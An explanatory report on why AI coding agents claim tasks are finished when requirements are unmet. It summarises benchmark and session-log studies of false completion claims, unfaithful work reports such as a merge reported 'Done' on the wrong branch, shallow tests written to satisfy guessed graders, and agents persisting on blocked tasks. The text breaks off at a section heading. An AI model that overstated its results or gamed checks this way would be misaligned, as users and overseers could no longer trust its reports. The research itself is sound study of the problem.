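# How AI coding agents decide that a task is done, and why their own checks miss unmet requirements

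## What does "done" mean for a coding task?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and decides its own next step. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text, including code. Developers use coding agents to fix bugs, add features, move old programs to newer frameworks and build software from scratch. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A person types a request, and the agent works on it for minutes or hours, then returns the work with a short message about what it did.

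Usually the agent itself decides when to hand the work back. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for Claude Code users, the agent stops work on an ordinary request when the model judges the task complete or needs more information. That judgement can be wrong, because code can run and pass every test the agent tried but still lack something the user asked for or took for granted.

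### How a run proceeds and how it ends

A model on its own only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, gives it tools, limits and rules for ending a run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model then outputs either a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a message with no tool call. Control then returns to the user, regardless of the state of the code.

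In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks for a fix to a login module's failing tests. The model runs the project's tests, and three fail. Next, it reads two files. It then edits one of them and reruns the tests, which now pass. Its fourth reply reports the fix in one sentence and contains no tool call, which ends the run.

An agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of its actions and the results it saw. The last message is the final report, in which the agent tells the user what it did and what state the work is in. An agent makes a completion claim when it states in the final report that the task is finished and names no gaps.

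Some harnesses make ending a run a separate action. In *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents end a run by calling a tool named `task_complete`, and a field in that call lets them declare that they could not verify their work. A harness can also cut a run off, which Chen and colleagues did after 80 steps or after three replies in a row without a tool call. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of turns and the spending, but both caps are off by default. A run that reaches neither cap and has no error gets the result label `success`, which only records that the model finished normally. The basic loop doesn't compare the code with the request, so a run that leaves broken code can get the same label.

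In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) define h(k) as everything the agent has observed after command k, which includes the task, its own replies and all outputs so far. The code at that point is a patch (a set of changes) π(k), and its correctness, Q(π(k)), is 1 if it passes the grading tests and 0 if it fails them. The agent can use only h(k) to decide when to stop, but the success of that decision depends on Q, which the agent never sees. *CodeActionBench* (2026), whose agents write programs to control a simulated robot, records the agent's own "done" report separately from the result of a hidden check. The reports were wrong in both directions, and some agents declared failure on work that had passed.

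### What does a test compare the code with?

A test is a small program that runs part of the software on a known input and compares the result with an expected one. Many projects come with tests that the agent can run, and the agent can also write its own tests during the task. Hidden tests are the ones that a benchmark uses for grading and the agent cannot see.

An oracle is whatever settles whether an output is right, such as a specification, a reference program or an expert. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks and takes its oracles from outside sources where possible, such as a programming language's official test suite or an unmodified copy of the database SQLite. An agent working on a task may have no such oracle, and then it supplies the expected results itself. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty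 as the test-oracle problem. A test written by a language model may encode a wrong expectation, and then neither passing nor failing it shows whether the code is right.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists three things that work can be checked against: the model's own expectation, a written specification, and the requirement that the system exists to meet. Software engineers have long made a related distinction between verification, which is checking that the code does what its author intended, and validation, which is checking that it does what the user needed. An agent's own tests are verification, and they validate the code only as far as the agent understood the need correctly. A written specification helps, but it can be wrong too, and code that reproduces its errors will pass every check against it.

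Reading the code is another way to check it. In a self-review, the model that wrote the code checks it by reading or testing. In an independent review, the checker is another model, a program or a person that did not write the code.

### Explicit and implicit requirements

An explicit requirement is stated in the request or in a document the request cites. An implicit requirement is one that nobody stated but that a competent person in the field would take as given. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) defines implicit requirements similarly, as those that users expect but never state. Yao and colleagues include both kinds in the full set of requirements for a prompt, but they define implicit requirements more narrowly, as those that follow from the prompt together with the documented behaviour of the existing code. For example, a rounding rule that every accountant knows but no project file records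 is an implicit requirement under the broader definition but may fall outside theirs.

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes real cases from moving an old business system to a new platform. The agent carried over rules that were explicit in the old code, such as validation checks, but dropped rules that were in optional parameters or query filters and not labelled as business rules. For example, one filter admitted only records with a colour number above zero, and another setting removed the "energy" type from a list of consumption types.

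It is not always clear which unstated requirements a task includes. In one task that Yao and colleagues examined, a program had to accept a setting made up of a format name, a colon and a file path. The prompt did not mention paths containing a colon. The reference solution handled them, but many agents' solutions did not. Yao and colleagues blamed the prompt and did not count the omission against the agents. This seems fair, but another reader could reasonably expect a careful programmer to cover such an ordinary edge case.

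### When is a completion criterion ill-defined?

Claude Code has a command that keeps the agent working until a stated condition holds. According to Anthropic, a good condition usually has one measurable end state, a stated way to prove it (such as a test command that exits without error), and any constraints on what must not change along the way. Ordinary requests are often underspecified, meaning they omit information needed to decide what counts as finished.

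Some requests have no stated end point. A user who asks an agent to "make the encryption routines faster" hasn't specified how fast is fast enough. To grade work on such requests, Zeng and colleagues had to pick a threshold. They used the speedup of their own reference solution, and they concede that a better speedup may be possible.

Other requests allow several acceptable end states. If a user asks for a clear error message, dozens of wordings would do. The agent has to choose one, and a test that checks for a particular wording will fail other acceptable messages.

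Coding tasks are hardest to finish when only an expert can recognise that they are done. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes an agent that finished well-formed code that failed every test, because the agent did not know about two agreements between parts of the system that reading the code was unlikely to reveal. Someone who had worked on that system would have known to ask about them, but the agent never looked for them, and its recorded reasoning showed no sign that anything was missing.

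### An invented example: exporting invoices

In a hypothetical example, a user asks a coding agent to add a feature to a small company's billing web application that exports invoices to a spreadsheet file. The request has five stated requirements and three implicit ones.

| Requirement | Source | Agent's own test | In the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A button on the invoice page downloads a spreadsheet file | stated | passes | met |
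| 2. The columns are number, customer, date and amount | stated | passes | met |
| 3. The export follows the date range chosen on the page | stated | passes | met |
| 4. The newest invoice comes first | stated | passes | met |
| 5. The file name contains the account name | stated | none | met |
| 6. Access rules still apply: users export only invoices they may view | implicit | none | met |
| 7. Amounts keep their precision | implicit | none | unmet |
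| 8. Accounts with several pages of invoices export in full | implicit | none | unmet |

The agent finds the function that fills the on-screen invoice page and reuses it for the export. That is a sensible choice, and it explains most of the results in the table. The function leaves out invoices the user isn't allowed to view, so requirement 6 holds even though the agent never tested it. But the function returns only fifty invoices at a time, because the screen shows fifty per page. It also rounds amounts to two decimals for display, while the company bills some services in fractions of a cent. A customer with 120 invoices gets a file with 50 of them and slightly wrong amounts. The agent's test account has only three invoices, all for round sums, so neither error appears in its tests. In its final report, the agent says that the export works and all tests pass.

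Every statement about the tests in that report is true. The agent wrote four tests and all four pass, so the pass rate is 100%. But the finished work meets only six of the eight requirements, which gives a requirement coverage of 75%. The task has still failed, because an accountant who adds up the amount column gets a wrong total with no warning. Benchmarks commonly apply the same strict standard. Zeng and colleagues, for example, give credit for a step only if it passes every check.

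The general form needs three sets. Let R be everything required, T everything tested and M everything that the finished work satisfies. A false completion is a completion claim made for work that leaves at least one requirement unmet, and it typically looks like this:

T ⊆ M, but R ⊄ M.

The code satisfies every tested requirement, but not every requirement of the task. In the example, the tested set T holds requirements 1 to 4, the satisfied set M holds 1 to 6, and the required set R holds 1 to 8. The two faults must be among requirements 5 to 8, which no test covers. Yao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the fixed tests of benchmarks. A solution that passes has been shown to match the task only on the tested behaviour, so any remaining defect is in required behaviour that no test covers.

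Their version assumes that the tests check only what the task requires, which isn't guaranteed when an agent writes its own tests. Suppose the company means the date of issue when it says "newest", but the agent sorts by date of payment and writes a test that expects this order. The test passes even though requirement 4 fails. T then contains something that was never in R, so the count of passing tests is even weaker evidence that the task is done than the example suggests. False completion is common in practice. Zeng and colleagues found that in about half of failed steps, the agent reported the step complete and named no shortcoming.

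### Three places where the gap can arise

An agent's tests can miss what the user required for three reasons. The request may omit something the agent needs to know. The agent may misunderstand or overlook information that was available, as with the payment dates. Or the agent may understand the requirement but write code that breaks it and run no test that would expose the fault.

A single fault can pass through all three. The user never mentioned that some accounts have several pages of invoices. A competent developer would have noticed the page limit in the reused function anyway, and a test with sixty invoices would have exposed the fault even if the developer had missed it. Where the fault entered still matters, because more tests help little when the agent derives them from the same misreading.

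*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring the three places separately. Li and colleagues built 100 tasks, with 512 requirements in total, from real freelance software jobs and gave nine models an incomplete request for each. Each agent first questioned a simulated client. The researchers then started two separate runs from the record of that conversation. In one, the agent built the software and submitted it for acceptance tests, and in the other, it answered questions about what the client wanted.

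GPT-5.6 Luna failed 25 of the 100 tasks even when it received all the requirements at the start. In the main experiment, some of the trouble came from misreading the requirements. When asked about requirements that the request had left out but the client had then fully disclosed, the models got between 2.8% and 6.4% wrong. Depending on the model, between 6.1% and 7.8% of all requirements were explained correctly in one run but not met by the code written in the other. The agents could test their code before submitting it, so in these cases their checks either missed the fault or did not stop them from submitting. This evidence is indirect because the correct explanations and the failing code came from separate runs.

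## How often do agents report finished work that is not finished?

In the invoice example, nothing in the agent's final report indicated that anything was missing. Researchers have measured how often this happens on benchmarks and in logs of real coding sessions. On benchmarks, they use hidden tests to check whether the work is complete. In logs, they rely on users' complaints or compare the final report with the recorded actions. The published percentages differ widely, largely because the studies count different things.

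### A benchmark of long, dependent tasks

The most detailed benchmark figures come from Multi-step SWE, Zeng and colleagues' set of 69 programming tasks. Each task is a chain of 5 to 15 steps, with 574 steps in all. Each step is a complete engineering request with a time limit of two to four hours, and it starts from the code the agent left after the previous step. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then updates it one version at a time until it runs Lua 5.5.

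In other tasks, agents must speed up a library, rebuild a project's features release by release, or move an old application to current frameworks. Hidden tests check the new requirements of each step, and in most tasks they also check that behaviour from earlier steps still works. An agent solves a task only if it passes every step.

Zeng and colleagues ran nine models four times on each task. The models worked in four harnesses, so each score applies to a model and harness together.

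| Model | Runs that solved the whole task | Tasks solved in at least one of four runs | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5% | 15.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.0% | 8.7% | 24.4% |
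| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 2.9% | 5.8% | 22.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13.9% |

Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks went unsolved by every model in every run. The top two models are too close to rank because their 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at 11.6% to 25.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9.8% to 26.1% for Claude Fable 5.1.

Agents did much better on single steps than on whole tasks, but the steps are not independent. Agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a pass and only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Harder tasks and weaker models explain some of that difference, but inherited faults probably do too. An agent can do everything new in step six correctly and still fail because of something it broke in step three. If it then reports step six as complete, the report is false, because the step also required the earlier behaviour to keep working. But since one mistake can cause several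 steps to fail, the number of failed steps overstates the number of separate mistakes.

### What agents claimed when they stopped

Zeng and colleagues sampled 2,157 steps to see what agents told the user at the end of each one. Claude Opus 5.5 read the agent's last messages from each step and gave the step one of four labels, without knowing which model had written the messages or whether the step had passed. The researchers then weighted the results to match the true numbers of passed and failed steps.

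In 52% of failed steps, the agent claimed that the work was complete. In another 26%, it named a specific problem, such as a failing check or a missing feature, and stopped anyway, typically with about an hour left. It said it stopped because of the time limit in 3% of failed steps and wrote no final report in 19%. Reports that name a problem are not false completions, because the user learns that something is missing, but they may still leave out other gaps.

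Agents also made a completion claim in 73% of passed steps. They made no such claim in the other 27%, so a missing claim does not always mean the work is bad.

### How much a completion claim is worth

These figures are enough to work out how far a reader should trust a completion claim. Let F mean that a step failed and C that the agent made a completion claim. Across all nine models, 65% of steps failed, so by Bayes' rule:

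P(F | C) = (0.65 × 0.52) / (0.65 × 0.52 + 0.35 × 0.73) = 0.338 / 0.594 ≈ 0.57

For every 1,000 steps, 650 fail and 350 pass. Agents claim completion on 338 of the failed steps and about 256 of the passed ones, so 338 of about 594 claims, or 57%, are false.

The overall failure rate is 65%. The chance of failure is 57% when the agent ends a run by claiming the work is complete, and about 77% when it doesn't. The claim is weak evidence of success because agents make it in 52% of failed runs, compared with 73% of successful ones. It therefore multiplies the odds of success by 0.73 / 0.52, or about 1.4. If agents made the claim every time, the factor would be 1 and the claim would provide no information.

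On easier work, most completion claims would be true, mainly because most of the work would be fine anyway. If only 10% of a user's tasks failed and the same factor of 1.4 applied, a completion claim would lower the chance of failure from 10% to about 7%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the factor stays the same on easier tasks.

Agents claimed completion on 52% of failed steps, and 57% of all completion claims were false. About 34% of all steps (338 of every 1,000) failed but came with a completion claim. These results can sound contradictory when people quote them without saying what each is a percentage of.

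There are large differences between models. Zeng and colleagues give these figures for the two models with the most reliable claims and the one with the least reliable:

| Model | Steps that failed | Completion claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

When Claude Opus 5.5 claims a step is complete, the odds that the step failed drop by more than half, compared with only about a quarter for Grok 4.7. The two Claude models did better partly because they passed more steps, but they were also more likely to report gaps when a step failed. They did so in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model exceeded 37%.

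However, the labelling was done by Claude Opus 5.5, which also had the best results. It was not told which model wrote each message, but it may identify an admission more easily when the wording resembles its own. A second, independent labelling of 209 steps gave the same label in 94.5% of comparisons. This shows that the labels are consistent, but it would not reveal a bias shared by both rounds. A check by human readers would help, especially for the comparison between models.

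Some failed steps are arguably not false completions, because in the speed tasks an agent could write correct, faster code and still miss the threshold set by the reference solution. The published counts imply that roughly one failed step in eight was of this kind. Even if agents claimed completion on every one of those steps, and all those claims were counted as true, about 43% of completion claims would still be false.

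### Complaints in real coding sessions

Multi-step SWE differs from everyday sessions in that its tasks are very hard and no user replies while the agent works. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Developers used the agent inside a code editor in some sessions and from the command line in others.

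Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes. In a second pass, the same model discarded those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine. GPT-5.4 then assigned each episode one or more types.

Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes. Only violations of a developer's explicit rules (38.33%) and misread intentions (26.95%) were more common. In a typical case, the agent said an interface feature worked, and the developer immediately replied that it still failed. In over a quarter of the episodes with inaccurate self-reporting, the agent also violated an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when the required file was missing.

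These percentages do not measure how often agents misreport their work. The 22.58% is a share of complaints, and one session can contain several. The data leave out any false completion that a developer missed, or noticed and fixed without complaining. The study also does not count the completion claims that were true. It does show that developers regularly encounter false reports in ordinary work, and that the problem is not an artifact of benchmarks.

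It is unclear whether inaccurate self-reporting became more common between February 2025 and April 2026. Its share of episodes rose, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so inaccurate reports per message may have fallen too. The rise in share was not statistically significant within editor sessions or within command-line sessions. Some of it may come from a shift toward command-line sessions, which became more common later in the period and where self-reporting problems make up a larger share of episodes (26.66%, against 20.36% in editors).

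Agents rarely fixed problems on their own. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 1,504 of the 16,118 episodes of all types. In 91.49% of those 1,504, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it corrected itself without being asked. The 2.99% figure is probably too low for coding sessions in general, because a study based on developers' objections will include few cases where the agent corrected itself without one.

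### Reports sampled without waiting for a complaint

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of 500 sessions from SWE-chat, one of the two collections behind the previous study. The researchers selected one report from each session where they could, and 435 reports remained after they removed items that were out of scope or unclear. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool outputs, and a second verified the result. They marked a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records supported, but they did not mark a claim as unfaithful only because a test was missing.

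The study found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Of those 162, 62 contained one such claim and 100 contained two or more.

This is better evidence about everyday use than the share of complaints, because it includes reports that no user questioned. But the sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, mostly early adopters working on public code. Yang and colleagues also left some claims unresolved because there was too little evidence in the records to judge them. They counted a report with only unresolved claims as having no unfaithful ones, so the true share among these 435 reports could be higher.

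The 37.24% is close to the 34% of steps in Multi-step SWE that were false completions, but the two figures measure different things. An unfaithful claim can be a minor error in a report on finished work, such as a wrong count of files. An agent can also describe every action accurately and still overlook a requirement that appears nowhere in its records.

### What kinds of claims are unfaithful?

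In a separate part of the study, Yang and colleagues started with complaints already labelled as inaccurate self-reporting in the 20,574-session study. They kept cases in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. This gave them 339 claims they could classify, a few of which belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
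|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent raised a default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all findings, but the search page still asked for 100 |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent explained missing output with a rule about a tool that the user's own output contradicted |
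| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new fix as deployed and healthy, but the health result belonged to an older version |

Overstated task success is the category closest to false completion. In its largest group, with 110 claims, the agent reported work as complete when part of it was missing. In one case, a user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form, checked that the project still built, and reported that all changes were in place. But the separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still used plain text boxes.

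In another 71 claims, the agent promised behaviour that the code did not provide under some relevant condition, as with the search limit. In the remaining 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole feature worked. For example, one agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it immediately afterwards.

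The 37.24% and 69.3% figures come from different samples, so their product, about a quarter, is not a reliable estimate of the share of all reports that overstate success. The 339 unfaithful claims are ones that a user noticed and the agent later admitted. Users probably notice a broken feature more often than a wrong explanation, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of the unfaithful claims that nobody questions.

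### A merge reported as "Done"

In one of these cases, an agent did a lot of successful work, then falsely reported that the task was finished. A contributor had opened a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) from a fork, their own copy of the project's repository. The changes in the pull request conflicted with other changes in the project.

The agent merged the two sets of changes and ran 225 tests, which all passed. It then uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork, so the pull request did not contain the merged code.

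The user asked about the conflicts that the pull request still showed. The agent looked up which branch the pull request used and tried uploading to a branch of that name, but the pull request did not change. It then discovered that it had been using the wrong repository. It connected to the fork, uploaded the merge there, and checked that the pull request now pointed to the new code and could be merged.

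None of the 225 tests could have caught this fault, because they tested the code, which was fine. The unmet requirement was about where the code had to go. The agent could have found the right destination before it reported the work as done, since it later found it with tools it already had. The final check on the pull request would have exposed the problem the first time.

In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with the problem took a mean of 4.29 further user turns, with a median of three. The agent's recorded working time averaged 12.71 minutes, with a median of 5.57. This excludes the time users spent reading, testing and writing replies, but it includes work that would have been necessary anyway, such as getting the merge into the contributor's fork.

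Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. The broken software itself may account for part of that difference. None of these figures covers false completions that users didn't notice, which prompt no follow-up messages but may cause more damage later.

### When the agent's own records contradict its report

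An agent can falsely claim that a task is complete whether or not it has seen evidence to the contrary. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, come closer to measuring the cases where it has seen such evidence. They gave coding agents 25 tasks that involved building, extending or improving another AI agent, then compared each coding agent's final report with its trajectory, the software it delivered, and the feedback it had received.

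In tasks that started from nothing, 6 of 42 final reports said work was complete when these records showed it was not. In tasks to improve an existing agent, 3 of 19 did. Together, that is 9 of 61 reports, or about 15%.

The 15% figure is far below the 57% from Multi-step SWE, but it covers only claims that the agent could have corrected by looking at its own records. The 57% also includes mistakes that only the hidden tests revealed, so the lower figure does not mean that the work was better. On tasks that started from scratch, the delivered software scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on cases the coding agents had not seen, and 20 of 50 runs scored zero. Much of the work was therefore poor even where the records did not contradict the report.

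All nine contradicted reports claimed the work was complete, and Wang and colleagues found no contradiction in any report that admitted partial failure. This suggests that users should take such admissions seriously, but the sample is small and an admission of failure was unlikely to be false on these tasks. It would be false only if the work were complete, and only three of the 50 runs that started from nothing scored above 50. Agents do make false admissions on other tasks, such as the robot-control tasks in *CodeActionBench*.

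### What developers publish about their own models

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model. According to the blog Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

That is a large improvement if the two models faced the same test, but the figure is second-hand and is not a rate of false completion. An agent can wrongly report that its work is complete without being dishonest, which may be why the figure looks so much better than the benchmark results for a closely related model. In Multi-step SWE, 38% of Claude Fable 5.1's completion claims were false. The choice of tasks also matters, because a test designed to tempt a model into hiding a failure will give a different rate from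 a sample of ordinary requests.

OpenAI similarly warns, in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

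## Why do agents stop where they do?

An agent may stop with work unfinished because it has run out of time or room for more text, or because it judges the work complete. Training may have taught it to do just enough to satisfy a likely grader. It may also have no accepted way to stop with the task unfinished. These explanations can overlap, since training could lead an agent to judge its work complete too soon. But they lead to different predictions. More time should help an agent that ran out of it, and an agent that had no accepted way to stop early should behave differently when given one.

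### Most failing agents had time left

In Multi-step SWE, a timer in the workspace shows the agent how much time remains in the step. Zeng and colleagues found that only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of the time allowed, leaving 77 to 93 minutes unused. Only Qwen 3.8 Max (39% of its failed steps) and MiMo 2.6 Pro (24%) often ran out of time.

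Successful runs also took about as long as failed ones. When a model passed a step in some attempts and failed it in others, the median ratio of the two durations was 1.05. This comparison controls for the step's difficulty, but it leaves out steps that a model never passed.

More time might still help, but Zeng and colleagues say they cannot tell from their runs, because failing agents seldom used all the time they had. A longer limit alone would probably change little for an agent that stops a third of the way through the current limit.

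A long run can also exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. If this had ended a run abruptly, the agent would probably have left no final report. The report was missing in 19% of failed steps, and the time limit probably ended many of those runs, so abrupt endings from too much text can explain only a minority of failures. An agent nearing the text limit might also wrap up early with a normal report, which the timing data would not reveal.

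### Stopping when the checks pass

Agents in Multi-step SWE typically stopped once their own tests or the step's public tests passed. Some stopped despite a warning sign. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was extending PDAL, a library for three-dimensional point data, and saw NaN ("not a number") where the documentation called for 0. It accepted the value because the previous release also produced it, and stopped with more than three hours left.

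On easier tasks, agents often continue after the code is already right. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, studied this on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real bug reports and feature requests. They saved the code after every action the agent took, then ran the hidden tests on each version once the run was over. If the code first passes after action F and the run ends at action S, then:

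termination lag = S − F, and its share of the run = (S − F) / S.

In successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the median lag was 16 actions (35% of the run) for the model Qwen3-Coder and 57 actions (60%) for Laguna-XS.2. It was 54% of the run for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna, both newer commercial models.

This extra work may still be useful. Depending on the model and benchmark, the agent's first edit to the source code was already correct in 38% to 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct version, but the agent could not see the hidden tests, so it had to check. Running tests, writing checks and building the project made up 48% to 63% of the actions after the first correct version. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and finished with faulty code.

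An agent that works until its own checks pass would produce both results. On a small bug, the code is often right before the agent finishes checking, but on a step that takes hours, the checks can pass while requirements are still unmet. Passing and failing runs also last about as long as each other, which fits this account because a passing check looks the same to the agent whether or not the work meets the requirements. This is an inference from the studies' combined results, since they used different models and tasks.

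### How training could teach an early stop

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the results. In a simple version, the model tries the same task eight times. A grading program runs tests on the final code from each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the average for the eight attempts. It makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

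Suppose three of the eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.375, so each successful attempt scores 0.625 above it and each failure 0.375 below. The message that ends the run is one of the actions the algorithm adjusts. If most successful attempts ended right after the first passing check, the model becomes more likely to stop there. A failed attempt gets 0 whether the model admits the failure or claims success.

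A small calculation shows when further work would pay. Let p be the chance that the code is right when the agent's first check passes. Let g be the chance that further work repairs faulty code, and b the chance that it breaks correct code. Stopping earns an average reward of p. Continuing earns p(1 − b) + (1 − p)g, which is higher only if:

(1 − p)g > pb.

In an invented example, g = 0.2 and b = 0.04. If the first passing check is right 90% of the time, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.036, so stopping is better. If it is right only 35% of the time, the left side is 0.13 and the right side is 0.014, so continuing is much better. A model trained mostly on easier tasks would learn to stop at the first passing check, which would hurt it on harder ones. Any penalty for long runs would strengthen the habit.

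This shows how training could cause early stopping, but not that it does. The nearest controlled evidence is in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), which compares several ways of training the same starting model. Rewarding only correct code raised the share of issues solved at the first attempt from 35.2% to 39.6%, but raised "verification precision", a score for the model's own checking, only from 26.8 to 28.5. Also rewarding verification raised the two figures to 43.0% and 41.7. When the researchers shuffled that extra reward, verification precision reached only 31.5.

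So a model can learn to write more correct code without getting much better at checking it. This supports one step in the explanation. A direct test would be to train the same model with different rewards and compare where each version stops on long tasks.

### One practitioner's account of guessed graders

Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes a more specific habit, observed while training and evaluating coding agents. In its written reasoning, the agent considers which tests the evaluation will probably run. It then writes a couple of easy tests and declares the task done as soon as they pass. Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole, for example by rewriting a test so that it always passes. The tests here are genuine but shallow. In an example Fu takes from Google DeepMind, an agent tests only that a function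 returns an empty list when given one, then writes a function that always returns an empty list.

This is one practitioner's observation, without a count of runs or a comparison group. Fu also reports that the habit tends to get worse in larger models and that forcing the agent to keep going helps a lot, but gives no figures for either claim.

Fu links the habit to what OpenAI and Apollo Research call reward seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. According to Fu, the two organizations saw this tendency grow during a training run on coding tasks, with no safety training. This is better evidence because it follows one model over time, but it concerns a general tendency, not when agents stop.

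Another OpenAI result that Fu cites fits this explanation less well. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, training raised the rate at which a model remarked that it might be under evaluation from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, the rate stayed at zero. Most coding benchmarks are tests of ability, so agents may rarely mention a grader while working on them. An agent could still have learned shallow checking from past graders and repeat it without thinking of a grader during the task, in which case its written reasoning would not show the cause.

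### Agents that continue on blocked tasks

If agents work until a check passes, they should have trouble when no check can pass. Chen and colleagues tested this with the benchmark ImpasseBench. They took 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks and added one of twelve obstacles to the agent's environment. Some obstacles required outside help, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. Others prevented testing but still allowed a fix, and others cleared up after a retry. In one condition, the reported bug was already gone. Eight models produced 19,371 trajectories of up to 80 actions each.

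To separate reasonable effort from pointless persistence, Chen and colleagues marked the action at which each agent had seen enough to know that it was stuck. Let q(t) equal 1 once the agent's record up to action t meets the evidence rule for the obstacle. The marked point is:

t\* = min{t : q(t) = 1}.

For the locked source folder, the rule requires a refused edit and evidence of the cause, such as a file listing that shows another account as the owner. For a lost connection, it requires three failures in a row, because the temporary version of that fault clears after two failures. The researchers chose these thresholds, and reaching one does not prove that no other approach would work.

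When the obstacle required outside help, agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of about 7.5 actions. A third of runs still continued until the budget was gone. The budget was not unusually tight, since 98.5% of runs with no obstacle or only a temporary one finished within it. Some agents also made unsafe requests after they were blocked.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the runs, giving the agents an escalation tool and an instruction on when to use it. The tool ends the run and sends a person a description of the obstacle and the help needed.

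| Runs that needed outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Ended within ten actions of sufficient evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Mean tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Mean number of actions to reach sufficient evidence | 7.51 | 7.52 |

With or without the tool, agents took equally long to discover that they were stuck, but those with it were much more likely to act on that discovery. This strongly supports the idea that agents continue because they lack an accepted way to stop. However, agents without the tool could already end honestly by submitting their work marked as unverified. The change added both a dedicated action and an instruction approving its use, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

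The models also differed widely in how often they exhausted the budget. Without the tool, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra never did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did in about 90% of runs and Kimi K2.5 in 87%. The tool cut those two rates by 65 and 73 percentage points, respectively. The smaller of two Qwen3-Coder models also almost never exhausted it, but it used the tool in only 19.7% of runs and usually marked its work as unverified. Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence to training that rewards completion, but they did not test this. The differences between models suggest that such training does not always have the same result.

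That Qwen3-Coder model received a different aid on 102 other tasks. A program in the harness watched for failed attempts that together pointed to an obstacle, then reminded the agent of them. On tasks that needed outside help, the escalation rate rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. After an escalation, a script removed the obstacle and let the agent continue, and the share of tasks solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The reminder contained only information the agent had already seen, so the model had been failing to use it.

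Making it easier to hand off a task can also lead agents to give up too soon. In 816 runs with a connection fault that cleared after two failed calls, agents with the tool handed over ten tasks without having written any fix. Nine of the ten were from GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the two models that never exhausted the budget in the first place. Nearly all the handoff messages described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% gave only a partial account of what the agent had already done and checked.

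### Permission to change nothing

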